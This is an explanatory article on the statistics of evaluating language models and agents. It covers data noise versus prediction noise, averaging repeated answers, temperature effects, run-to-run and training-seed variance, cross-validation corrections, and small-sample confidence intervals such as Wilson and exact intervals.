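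*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Both runs used the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 and tried to add a feature to the web framework Django. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

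### Data noise and prediction noise

Let u be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly. The law of total variance splits the variance of the model's marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) into two parts:

total variance = variance of u across questions + average of u(1 − u)

Part of the noise is data noise, which exists because questions vary in difficulty and the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. The rest is prediction noise, which exists because the model's answer to a given question can change from run to run.

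Two imaginary models can both average 80 percent but have different kinds of noise. The first has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, so its data noise is zero and its prediction noise is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The second always gets the same 80 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong, so its prediction noise is zero and its data noise is 0.16. For both models, the standard error on 500 questions is 1.79 points, the same as Model A's.

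Telling these models apart takes a second run. The first model's mark would change on about 32 percent of the questions, and the second model's on none. On average, the share of marks that change between two runs is twice the prediction variance. Real models lie between these two extremes. The U-shaped distribution of question difficulty that Wang uses splits the variance exactly in half, so Model A has 0.08 of each kind.

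### What each error bar captures

If Model A's variance does split evenly, ten runs on the 500 questions allow several calculations:

| Calculation | Noise included | Result for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ten scores | Prediction noise of one run | 1.26 points |
| The same, divided by √10 | Prediction noise left in the ten-run average | 0.40 points |
| Standard error across questions, one run | Data noise and prediction noise | 1.79 points |
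| Standard error across questions, using each question's average over ten answers | Data noise and a tenth of the prediction noise | 1.33 points |

The spread over repeated runs does not include data noise, because every run uses the same questions. Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets a random 50 right and another gets a random 52 right. If both models always repeat their answers, the spread over repeated runs is zero and the 2-point gap looks certain. But the gap could easily reverse on another 100 questions, since the number each model gets right has a standard deviation of 5.

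Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 63.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error across tasks for one run is √(0.635 × 0.365 / 500), or 2.15 points, almost twice as large, so it matters which one is used. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. With so few tasks, the data noise they leave out could be large.

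Run-to-run noise alone is the right measure when the conclusion concerns only the questions in the benchmark. For example, a company may only want to know which agent is better at one job that it runs every night. Pairing the answers does not reduce this noise. On any given question, the two models' answers vary independently from run to run, so their prediction variances add.

Even for this purpose, the standard deviation of a few overall scores is a poor estimate. A better method is to calculate the variance of the repeated marks on each question and average these variances over the questions. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

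### Averaging several answers per question

An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by collecting K answers to each question and averaging them. Miller works through a case in which u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of u is then 1/12, and the average of u(1 − u) is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. Averaging divides only the second part by K:

variance per question = 1/12 + 1/(6K) = 1/4 × (1 + 2/K) / 3

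A single answer has a variance of 1/4, so averaging K answers per question leaves (1 + 2/K)/3 of that variance. Two answers per question remove a third of it and four remove half, but no number can remove more than two thirds. Using four times as many questions would remove three quarters, so new questions, when available, are more useful than repeated answers.

Averaging helps more in a paired comparison. Suppose that two models each have this spread of u, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The data variance of their difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. The prediction variances add up to 1/3. Prediction noise is therefore four fifths of the total, and averaging leaves a fraction (1 + 4/K)/5:

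| Answers per question | Variance left, one model's score | Variance left, paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| No limit | 33% | 20% |

Miller calculates that on a benchmark of 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest difference that a test detects 80 percent of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. (These figures rely on the slip about pairing described earlier. With the correct variance they are 12.9 and 6.8.)

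The evaluator must average within each question before calculating the standard error, because the ten answers to one question share its difficulty. For Model A's general ability, the correct standard error is the 1.33 points in the earlier table. Treating the ten runs as 5,000 independent answers would give √(0.16 / 5,000), or 0.57 points, and a "95 percent" interval built from that figure would contain the true value only about 60 percent of the time. The pooled figure also shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even though repeating the same 500 questions cannot remove the uncertainty about how the model would do on others. For a claim about only these 500 questions, 0.57 is too large, and the correct figure is 0.40.

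Averaging also means that the evaluator is comparing the expected accuracy of a single answer, which Wang points out may not be what matters to users. Suppose Model A has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question and Model B a 90 percent chance. If users take each model's most common answer from many attempts, both will score 100 percent. Or suppose that A has a 10 percent chance on every question, while B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B's average is five times as high, but if a program can check the answers, A will solve every question with enough attempts, while B will still solve only half.

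### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, even though it might take less computation than averaging repeated answers. The noise may simply move into the data variance, which that averaging cannot reduce.

Miller's example is a true-or-false benchmark on which u is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every u above one half becomes 1 and every u below one half becomes 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

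Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score, because the evaluator is then measuring a different system. If u is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67 percent at the original temperature and 75 percent at temperature 0, and the data variance grows about fivefold.

On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that prediction noise was higher at temperature 0.8 than at 0.2, data noise was lower, and the total was similar. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview, whose average score fell from 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 percent at temperature 0. The spread between runs did not shrink at temperature 0 for any of the six agents they tested, because rounding differences still made the runs diverge.

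For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer. This eliminates prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour.

### How large the two kinds of noise are

Miller gave the formulas but did not measure how much averaging helps in practice. Wang measured this by applying the variance split to every pair of models on each benchmark, a method called all-pairs comparison. Where several answers per question were available, Wang calculated the data noise and prediction noise of each pair's difference. The average of five answers still contains a fifth of the prediction noise. The method subtracts this remainder so that it is not counted as data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, skipping this correction produced errors of about 70 percent in the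 estimated data variance.

At ordinary temperatures, between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. Wang attributes this to similar training data and methods, which tend to make the same questions hard for current models.

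The benefit of averaging is clearest on HumanEval, where Wang shows how far it lowers the earlier thresholds of 11 points unpaired and 8 points paired:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
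| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing alone and averaging alone each reduce the threshold only to 8 points, but together they reduce it to between 2 and 4. Wang's model of question difficulty attributes this to two sources of noise. About half of each evaluated model's variance is data noise, which pairing largely cancels, and the other half is prediction noise, which averaging removes. The last 1 or 2 points of standard error remain because question difficulty always differs somewhat between models.

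Wang's other worked case compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), using SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired z-score was 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Wang estimates that the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. At that ratio, the theory predicts that averaging five results would roughly double the z-score, to about 3.6, which is close to the observed value. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different models, and the result describes only these two training runs, so it doesn't show what the same training methods would produce if repeated.

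Wang's website gives similar figures for training checkpoints. On SWE-bench Verified, the total paired standard error is 1.9 points, but the standard error from data noise alone is only 0.22. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the figures are 1.5 and 0.25. Data noise is small here because the checkpoints are closely related, and it would be larger in comparisons between models from different developers.

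### Run-to-run variation in agent benchmarks

Agents have more opportunities to diverge between runs than models that answer in a few words, and several studies from 2026 measured this variation. In the largest, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran three models with two sets of agent software at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8, with a median of 1.5.

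At that median, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would therefore differ by more than 4 points about 1 time in 20 on the same tasks, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from one run of each is weak evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement 80 percent of the time takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These counts account only for run-to-run noise, so 36 runs could establish a 1-point lead on these 500 tasks, but a claim about software repair in general would still be subject to data noise.

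Other benchmarks show variation of a similar size. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points for eight agents with three runs each. The gaps between most agents were larger than this noise, so the ranking hardly changed. The same two agents came first and second in every round, and the same one came last. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. Although that spread is small, the agent's results were inconsistent on half of the 32 test scenarios. It passed 15 of the others in every run and failed the remaining one in every run.

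*WatchPoint* (2026) provides an unintended test of run-to-run variation on web-development tasks. It compared an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who stepped in only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts had the same set-up, both at temperature 0. Yet 11.5 percent of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. If tasks changed independently, the overall score would have a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, because most changes would cancel out. Scores on individual projects, with around 20 tasks each, were far less stable. In a second comparison, using another model, one project's score fell from 60 to 25 percent.

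Short tasks can be much more predictable. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required only a correctly written request to a piece of software. Over ten runs at temperature 0, between 0.7 and 2.7 percent of the tasks changed result at least once. Repeating such a benchmark many times would mostly waste money.

A team choosing an agent for a single long task is at the other extreme. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between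 the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time, and reliable comparisons would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Run-to-run noise is the right measure here because the team cares only about this task, and the million test flights leave almost no other noise in the score.

Some benchmarks now repeat each task. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses four. Repeated attempts under one set-up cannot reveal errors that the set-up causes, such as the 6-point gap that Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources.

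## Comparing training methods rather than finished models

Model A's 4-point lead on the 500 questions could support the claim that A answers such questions better than B, or the claim that A's training method produces better models than B's and that other developers should therefore adopt it. A standard error over test questions is enough to assess the claim about the two models but not the claim about the methods, because training is partly random.

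A neural network starts from random numbers and usually reads its training examples in a random order. A seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines both. If the developers trained A again with a new seed, the new model would have a somewhat different accuracy. This variation is called training noise, and using more questions or more answers per question would not reduce it.

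Suppose that retraining would move each model's true accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With the 50–30 split of disagreements, the paired standard error was 1.78 points and the z-score 2.25. For the claim about methods, the training variances have to be added:

standard error = √(1.78² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.77 points

The z-score falls to 1.44 and the p-value rises to about 15 percent. With 50,000 questions instead of 500 and the same 4-point lead, the z-score would be about 22 for the two models but still only 1.9 for the two methods. The 1.5-point figure is an assumption, and the developers couldn't estimate it from one training run of each method.

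*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the distinction with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and sells it in every unit, so it needs the best classifier. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter that learns from each user's mail needs the best learning algorithm, because the filters its customers will use do not exist yet. Someone choosing a language model is in the instrument maker's position, while a researcher proposing a new training technique is in the email company's.

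### Cross-validation

To test a claim about methods, a researcher has to train each method more than once, preferably on different data. In the 1990s labelled data were often scarce, and researchers reused the same examples for training and testing. The usual technique was cross-validation. With 1,000 labelled examples and ten "folds", it works like this:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into ten folds of 100.
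2. Set the first fold aside and train both methods on the other 900 examples.
3. Test both resulting models on the 100 examples set aside, and record the difference in accuracy.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn, which gives ten differences.
5. Average the ten differences, and divide their standard deviation by √10 to get a standard error.

The last step is wrong, because dividing by √10 assumes ten independent results. The test folds do not overlap, but any two training sets share 800 of their 900 examples. If the 1,000 examples happen to suit method A, they will suit it in most of the ten rounds.

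Dietterich gives an example with two folds and a method that gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. Suppose the data contain a small cluster of points from one class beside a large cluster from the other. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, the method does badly in both rounds. In one round the training set contains none of the small cluster, so the method mislabels those points. In the other it contains all of them, and the method mislabels nearby points from the large cluster. If the small cluster divides evenly between the folds, the method does well in both rounds. The two results are therefore positively correlated.

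An even more popular technique at the time was to repeatedly split the data at random, for example into two thirds for training and one third for testing, and apply the same formula to the results. Here the test sets overlap as well.

### How often the tests raised false alarms

Dietterich measured how often five tests found a significant difference between equally good methods. Some experiments used two imaginary methods with the same overall error rate, each of which did badly on the half of the population where the other did well. Others used two real programs, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on three data sets. Dietterich handicapped the better program on each data set until the two were equally accurate, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

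The test based on repeated random splits had by far the most false alarms, and adding more splits increased them further. Dietterich concluded that researchers should never use it. Ten-fold cross-validation gave false alarms up to about 10 percent of the time, twice the 5 percent target. That rate corresponds to a standard error roughly a fifth too small. McNemar's test, applied to a single split, never exceeded the target.

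McNemar's test performed well even though it ignores training noise, probably because the test sets were small and the choice of test examples added much more noise than training did. On a benchmark with many thousands of questions, training noise can be the larger of the two, and the test could then produce many false positives when used to compare training methods. Dietterich advised using it for such comparisons only when the variation from training is believed to be small.

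For methods fast enough to train ten times, Dietterich recommended a new procedure, the 5×2 cv test. The researcher splits the data in half five times and, each time, trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other, so the two training sets in a split share no examples. Dietterich had found that the average over folds was sometimes far off, so the test divides only one of the ten differences between the methods' error rates by a standard error estimated from all five splits. The drawback is that each method trains on only half the data. Dietterich called all five tests approximate and the conclusions tentative, since the realistic experiments covered only two programs and three data sets.

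### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

The most widely useful repair came from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose that J splits give differences with variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

More splits shrink only the second term. The correlation also makes the results look too consistent, because the variance observed among them is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). To get the variance of the average, the researcher should therefore multiply the observed variance by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) instead of 1/J.

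The difficulty is that ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data used for testing, which makes the multiplier:

1/J + (number of test examples) / (number of training examples)

For ten random splits into 90 percent training and 10 percent test data, the multiplier rises from 1/10 to 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.211. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.45, and a z-score of 2.0 falls to about 1.4. Other designs need a larger correction:

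| Random splits | Training / test share | Uncorrected multiplier | Corrected multiplier | A z-score of 2.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 90 / 10 | 0.033 | 0.144 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 90 / 10 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 67 / 33 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.50 |

The table also shows why more splits produced more false alarms in Dietterich's experiments. The uncorrected multiplier shrinks towards zero as the number of splits grows, even though all the splits come from the same 1,000 examples.

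Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples each, drawn from a set of 20,000 images of letters. The uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far too often. With 90/10 splits, the corrected test rejected them at the intended rate or slightly less often. It was also better than the 5×2 cv test at finding real differences, and using more than 15 splits added little. The approximation for ρ treats a model's errors as if they depended on the size of its training set but not on which examples were in it, so it is least safe for methods whose results change a lot with the training data. Nadeau and Bengio call the approximation naive and acknowledge that it can err in either direction.

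How the data are divided can also determine whether a test finds a significant difference. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argued that a test should be judged partly by whether its result stays the same when it is repeated with a different random partition. Otherwise, two researchers comparing the same methods on the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

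### How much the seed matters

Cross-validation became less common as neural networks needed more computation to train. Researchers instead used one fixed training set and one fixed test set, and often ran each method only once. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) examined how reliable such comparisons were. It evaluated 50,000 LSTMs, which are neural networks that read text one word at a time, on five tasks that involve labelling words.

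Changing only the seed could produce differences with p-values below 0.0001. For two recent systems that find names in text, the seed moved the F1 score by about one point, enough to make the same system look state-of-the-art or mediocre. F1 combines the share of labelled names that are correct with the share of real names the system finds. In a companion paper, *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017), the largest gap among a great many pairs of runs with identical settings was 8.23 points.

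These p-values correctly indicated that the two trained networks differed in accuracy. But the same method had produced both networks, so the difference was not evidence that one method was better than another.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has its own literature on this problem. A program's early choices affect what it experiences next, so small differences between runs can grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) draws on earlier studies of how much Atari-playing programs vary between training runs and how many runs a comparison needs.

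Evidence from recent language models is more reassuring in some respects. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) studied how language models learn certain grammatical constructions. It compared models trained with three seeds for each of 3,264 pairings of a grammatical phenomenon with a configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061. The range of three normally distributed values averages 1.69 standard deviations, so if the scores are normally distributed, their typical standard deviation is about 0.036.

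The gap varied widely, however, so a training-noise estimate from one task is a poor guide to the noise on another. The median gap was 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.160. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena that the models had learned less well, averaging 0.177 on one with a mean accuracy of 75.2 percent. The learning score also compresses differences near chance, so it would show little disagreement between seeds on the hardest phenomena even if the seeds' raw accuracies varied.

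When reasoning models are tested on small sets of mathematics problems, noise in the answers can also hide the training noise. Suppose a developer trains such a model with several seeds and tests each version once on 30 problems, with scores near 50 percent. If half of the variance is prediction noise, as in Wang's model of question difficulty, the scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.125/30), or 6.5 points, even if every version is equally good. Averaging 32 answers per problem would reduce this to 1.1 points, and the developer could then see whether changing the seed made a difference of a few points.

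### Modelling the whole benchmarking process

Seeds are only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) treated the entire process as random, from the selection of the data to the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings that developers fix before training, such as the size of the correction to the network after each batch of examples. The five case studies covered image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and the binding of protein fragments to immune molecules.

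For each source of variation, the researchers held everything else fixed and trained with 200 different seeds. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated each of three automatic search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trial settings per search. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Random starting values generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. Tuning contributed about as much as the starting values, even though every search could try many settings. The combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on these benchmarks.

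On the three classification tasks, the ordinary formula for the standard error of a test score roughly predicted how much scores varied when the data were resampled. This suggests that this variation came mainly from the limited size of the test set. A standard error over test questions therefore captured the largest single source of variation in these cases, but it left out several others that were not negligible.

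Bouthillier and colleagues also found that adding sources of randomness can make an average more precise. If a researcher trains a method 100 times with new starting values but the same data split and settings, all 100 runs share the luck of that split and those settings. The formula is the same as for overlapping folds. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² from averaging two independent runs. The measurements showed a similar limit. When only the starting values varied, the average was at best about as precise as one from two full repetitions, no matter how many runs there were. When everything except the tuning varied, it was as precise as one from between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated too.

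Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two training methods, A and B, by how often A scores higher. The researcher trains A and B in pairs, with the same data split within each pair, and uses a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the share of pairs in which A scores higher. They consider A better if the whole interval is above 50 percent and its upper end is above 75 percent. The first condition is a significance test, and the second is meant to exclude differences too small to matter. The second condition is lenient, because an interval from 52 to 80 percent would pass even though A's true share might be barely over half.

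If scores are normally distributed, winning 75 percent of pairs means A's average lead is about 0.95 times the standard deviation of a single run's score. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a lead of this size takes 29 runs of each method. By the same formula, detecting a 60 percent win rate would take 181 runs of each, and a 55 percent win rate would take 722.

They compared this rule with common practice in simulations based on the five case studies:

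| Basis for calling A better | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of 50 pairs won | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs missed more real improvements than using one because the threshold did not account for the greater precision of the averages. Bouthillier and colleagues set the threshold at 1.9952 standard deviations of a single run's score to match the average published improvement. With 50 runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, so the threshold was about ten standard errors. As Bouthillier and colleagues point out, a t-test avoids this problem by adjusting the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. A two-standard-error rule would also make this adjustment, unlike a two-standard-deviation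 rule.

The study applies only partly to today's language models. In the two language tasks, every run started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and only the final layer's starting values differed between runs. The researchers left out variation from pretraining because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much. They also state that their framework does not apply to finished models that the user cannot retrain, such as those available only through a company's interface.

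### Unequal tuning

Suppose the developers of method A try 100 combinations of hyperparameters and keep the best, but try only five for method B. If the two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of different combinations varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 will on average be 2.5 points above the mean and the best of five only 1.2. A will then lead by about 1.3 points on average because its developers tried more combinations for it.

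This lead is a bias, which no standard error accounts for. Running both methods with many more seeds and testing the resulting models on many more questions would make the 1.3 points look more certain. A's model would really be the more accurate of the two, but the conclusion about the methods would be false.

Bouthillier and colleagues cite work in three areas where properly accounting for such uncontrolled factors changed the conclusions of earlier comparisons: recommender systems, removing unneeded parts of neural networks, and learning measures of similarity. Researchers have an incentive to tune a new method more carefully than the older one it is supposed to beat.

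Giving both methods the same number of trials is a reasonable start but may not be enough. If A has two settings to tune and B has eight, 100 trials cover A's possible settings much more thoroughly. But B may need fewer trials if its settings are well understood after years of use. One solution is to count the search for good settings as part of the method, as Bouthillier and colleagues do. The claim is then that A beats B when each is tuned with 100 trials. Other researchers can check this claim, but it may not hold for a different number of trials.

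### When a model is too expensive to train twice

Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a full training run, let alone 29. They can still make the claim about the finished models, using the paired standard error. For the claim about methods, they can calculate how much training noise would make the result non-significant. A's 4-point lead is significant as long as its total standard error is below 2.04 points. The questions alone contribute a standard error of 1.78 points, so training noise of just over 0.7 points in each method would be enough to remove significance. The developers would need a good reason to believe that the noise is smaller than that.

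Repeated runs of smaller models trained by the same methods could provide such a reason, if training noise does not increase with size. Repeating only the last stage of training also takes less compute, but it does not measure the noise from earlier stages. Saved checkpoints from one run are a weaker substitute because they share a starting point and most of their training, so they resemble overlapping folds more than independent runs.

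Testing the same two models on more benchmarks does not solve the problem either. If A had a lucky training run, it may do well on all of them, and significant results on ten benchmarks would still come from one run of each method.

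## Few runs, small test sets and scores near 0 or 100 percent

Developers who repeat a training run may do so only three or five times, and some of the hardest benchmarks have only a few dozen questions. With so little data, two can be the wrong multiplier even when the analyst uses the right formula for the standard error.

### Why three runs need a multiplier of 4.3

Suppose developers train methods A and B three times each, in pairs that share a data split, and A leads by 1, 2 and 3 points. The leads average 2 points and have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58 points, and the z-score is 3.5. The normal curve gives a p-value of about 0.0005, but the correct p-value is 0.07, so A's lead is not significant.

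The normal curve applies to an average divided by its true standard error. These developers had to estimate the standard error from three numbers, which can easily be close together by chance. A standard error estimated from three normally distributed values is less than half its true size in 22 percent of experiments, and the z-score is then more than twice what the true standard error would give.

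The t distribution, which grew out of Gosset's tables, allows for this extra uncertainty. Its tails are heavier than the normal curve's, especially when there are few degrees of freedom. For paired runs, the degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus one.

| Paired runs | Correct multiplier for a 5 percent test | False positives with a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 29.5% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 18.4% |
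| 5 | 2.78 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 7.7% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 5.5% |

If the runs are not paired and the two methods vary about equally, three runs of each method give four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78.

With 500 independent questions, the multiplier is 1.96, and using the t distribution makes no practical difference. But if the 500 questions come from ten passages of text, the clustered standard error is based on only ten independent groups, and the multiplier should be about 2.26. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts grouped by author and found that these formulas gave accurate intervals only when both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom were adjusted.

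The t multipliers are exact only if the differences are normally distributed. Differences between runs are usually close to normal, because each score is an average over many questions. Single right-or-wrong answers are not, and a larger multiplier does not always correct for this. If a model gets 20 of 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the margin of error is zero whatever the multiplier.

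### The central limit theorem and its limits

Under the central limit theorem, the average of independent draws from any distribution with a finite variance gets closer to following the normal curve as the number of draws grows without limit. The theorem does not guarantee a close match for a test of 20 questions, or of 200.

On 20 questions, a model can get only 21 different scores, so their distribution is a series of steps rather than a smooth curve. If the model's true accuracy is 95 percent, the scores also cluster near the 100 percent limit. The most serious problem is that the standard error is calculated from the observed score, so a score that is close to 100 percent by luck produces a standard error that is too small.

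A model with a true accuracy of 95 percent has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all 20 questions right. Its "95 percent" interval then runs from 100 to 100 percent and misses the true value. With 17, 18 or 19 right answers, the interval extends past 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 15-question mathematics competition and a 20-question benchmark in which agents spell out words with 26 tools, one for each letter.

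The coverage of the usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be calculated exactly from the probabilities of each possible score:

| True accuracy | 20 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| 95% | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 93% |

The reliability of the two-standard-error rule depends less on the number of questions than on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. A model with 99 percent accuracy gets about 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the two-standard-error interval around its score is no more likely to contain its true accuracy than the interval for a model with 80 percent accuracy on 100 questions. The same problem affects models that get almost everything wrong, as many do on a new, very hard benchmark.

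Coverage does not improve steadily as questions are added. For a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent, coverage is 95.1 percent with 17 questions but 91.9 percent with 40, because the possible scores fall differently around the interval's limits. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that this erratic behaviour is more persistent than statisticians had appreciated. They concluded that common textbook rules about when the interval is safe are "misleading and defective in several respects and cannot be trusted".

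### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve and the 1.96 but changes the standard error. For each possible true accuracy θ, the analyst asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that θ itself implies:

|score − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The Wilson interval contains every θ that satisfies the condition. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the condition becomes 1 − θ ≤ 0.192θ, so θ must be at least 0.839 and the interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

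Solving the condition for any score gives an interval centred between the observed score and 50 percent. Anglin explains that the centre is the score after adding about four imaginary answers, half right and half wrong. These added answers shift the centre a lot in a small sample and very little in a large one. For a score of 88 percent on 30 cases, the usual interval is 76.3 to 99.6 percent and the Wilson interval is 71.9 to 95.5 percent. On 300 cases, the intervals differ by half a point at each end.

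The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses coin-toss probabilities (the binomial distribution) instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5 percent chance of scoring at least as well as it did. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit θ satisfies θ²⁰ = 0.025, so θ is 0.832. The interval is guaranteed to have at least 95 percent coverage, but it usually has more, so it is wider than necessary.

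A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the model's accuracy before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the middle 95 percent of this distribution is the interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying inside the interval, an interpretation that many people wrongly apply to ordinary confidence intervals.

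| Method | 20 of 20 right | 15 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Score ± 1.96 standard errors | 100 to 100 | 56.0 to 94.0 |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100 | 53.1 to 88.8 |
| Exact | 83.2 to 100 | 50.9 to 91.3 |
| Beta, flat prior | 83.9 to 99.9 | 52.8 to 88.7 |

The last three methods agree closely, so avoiding the first matters much more than which of the others is used. The Beta interval excludes 100 percent after a perfect score only because it leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which resembles the Beta interval but uses a slightly different prior.

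Some recent evaluations already follow this advice. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counted how often chatbots showed certain behaviours in 30 responses to a single scenario. When all 30 showed a behaviour, it reported a Wilson interval of 88.6 to 100 percent and stated that the interval applied only to that scenario.

A Wilson interval still assumes independent answers. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models on games in repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history of play. Intervals that allowed for this sharing were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. With clustered data, correcting for dependence can matter far more than choosing between the Wilson interval and the normal approximation.

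### A comparison on 20 questions

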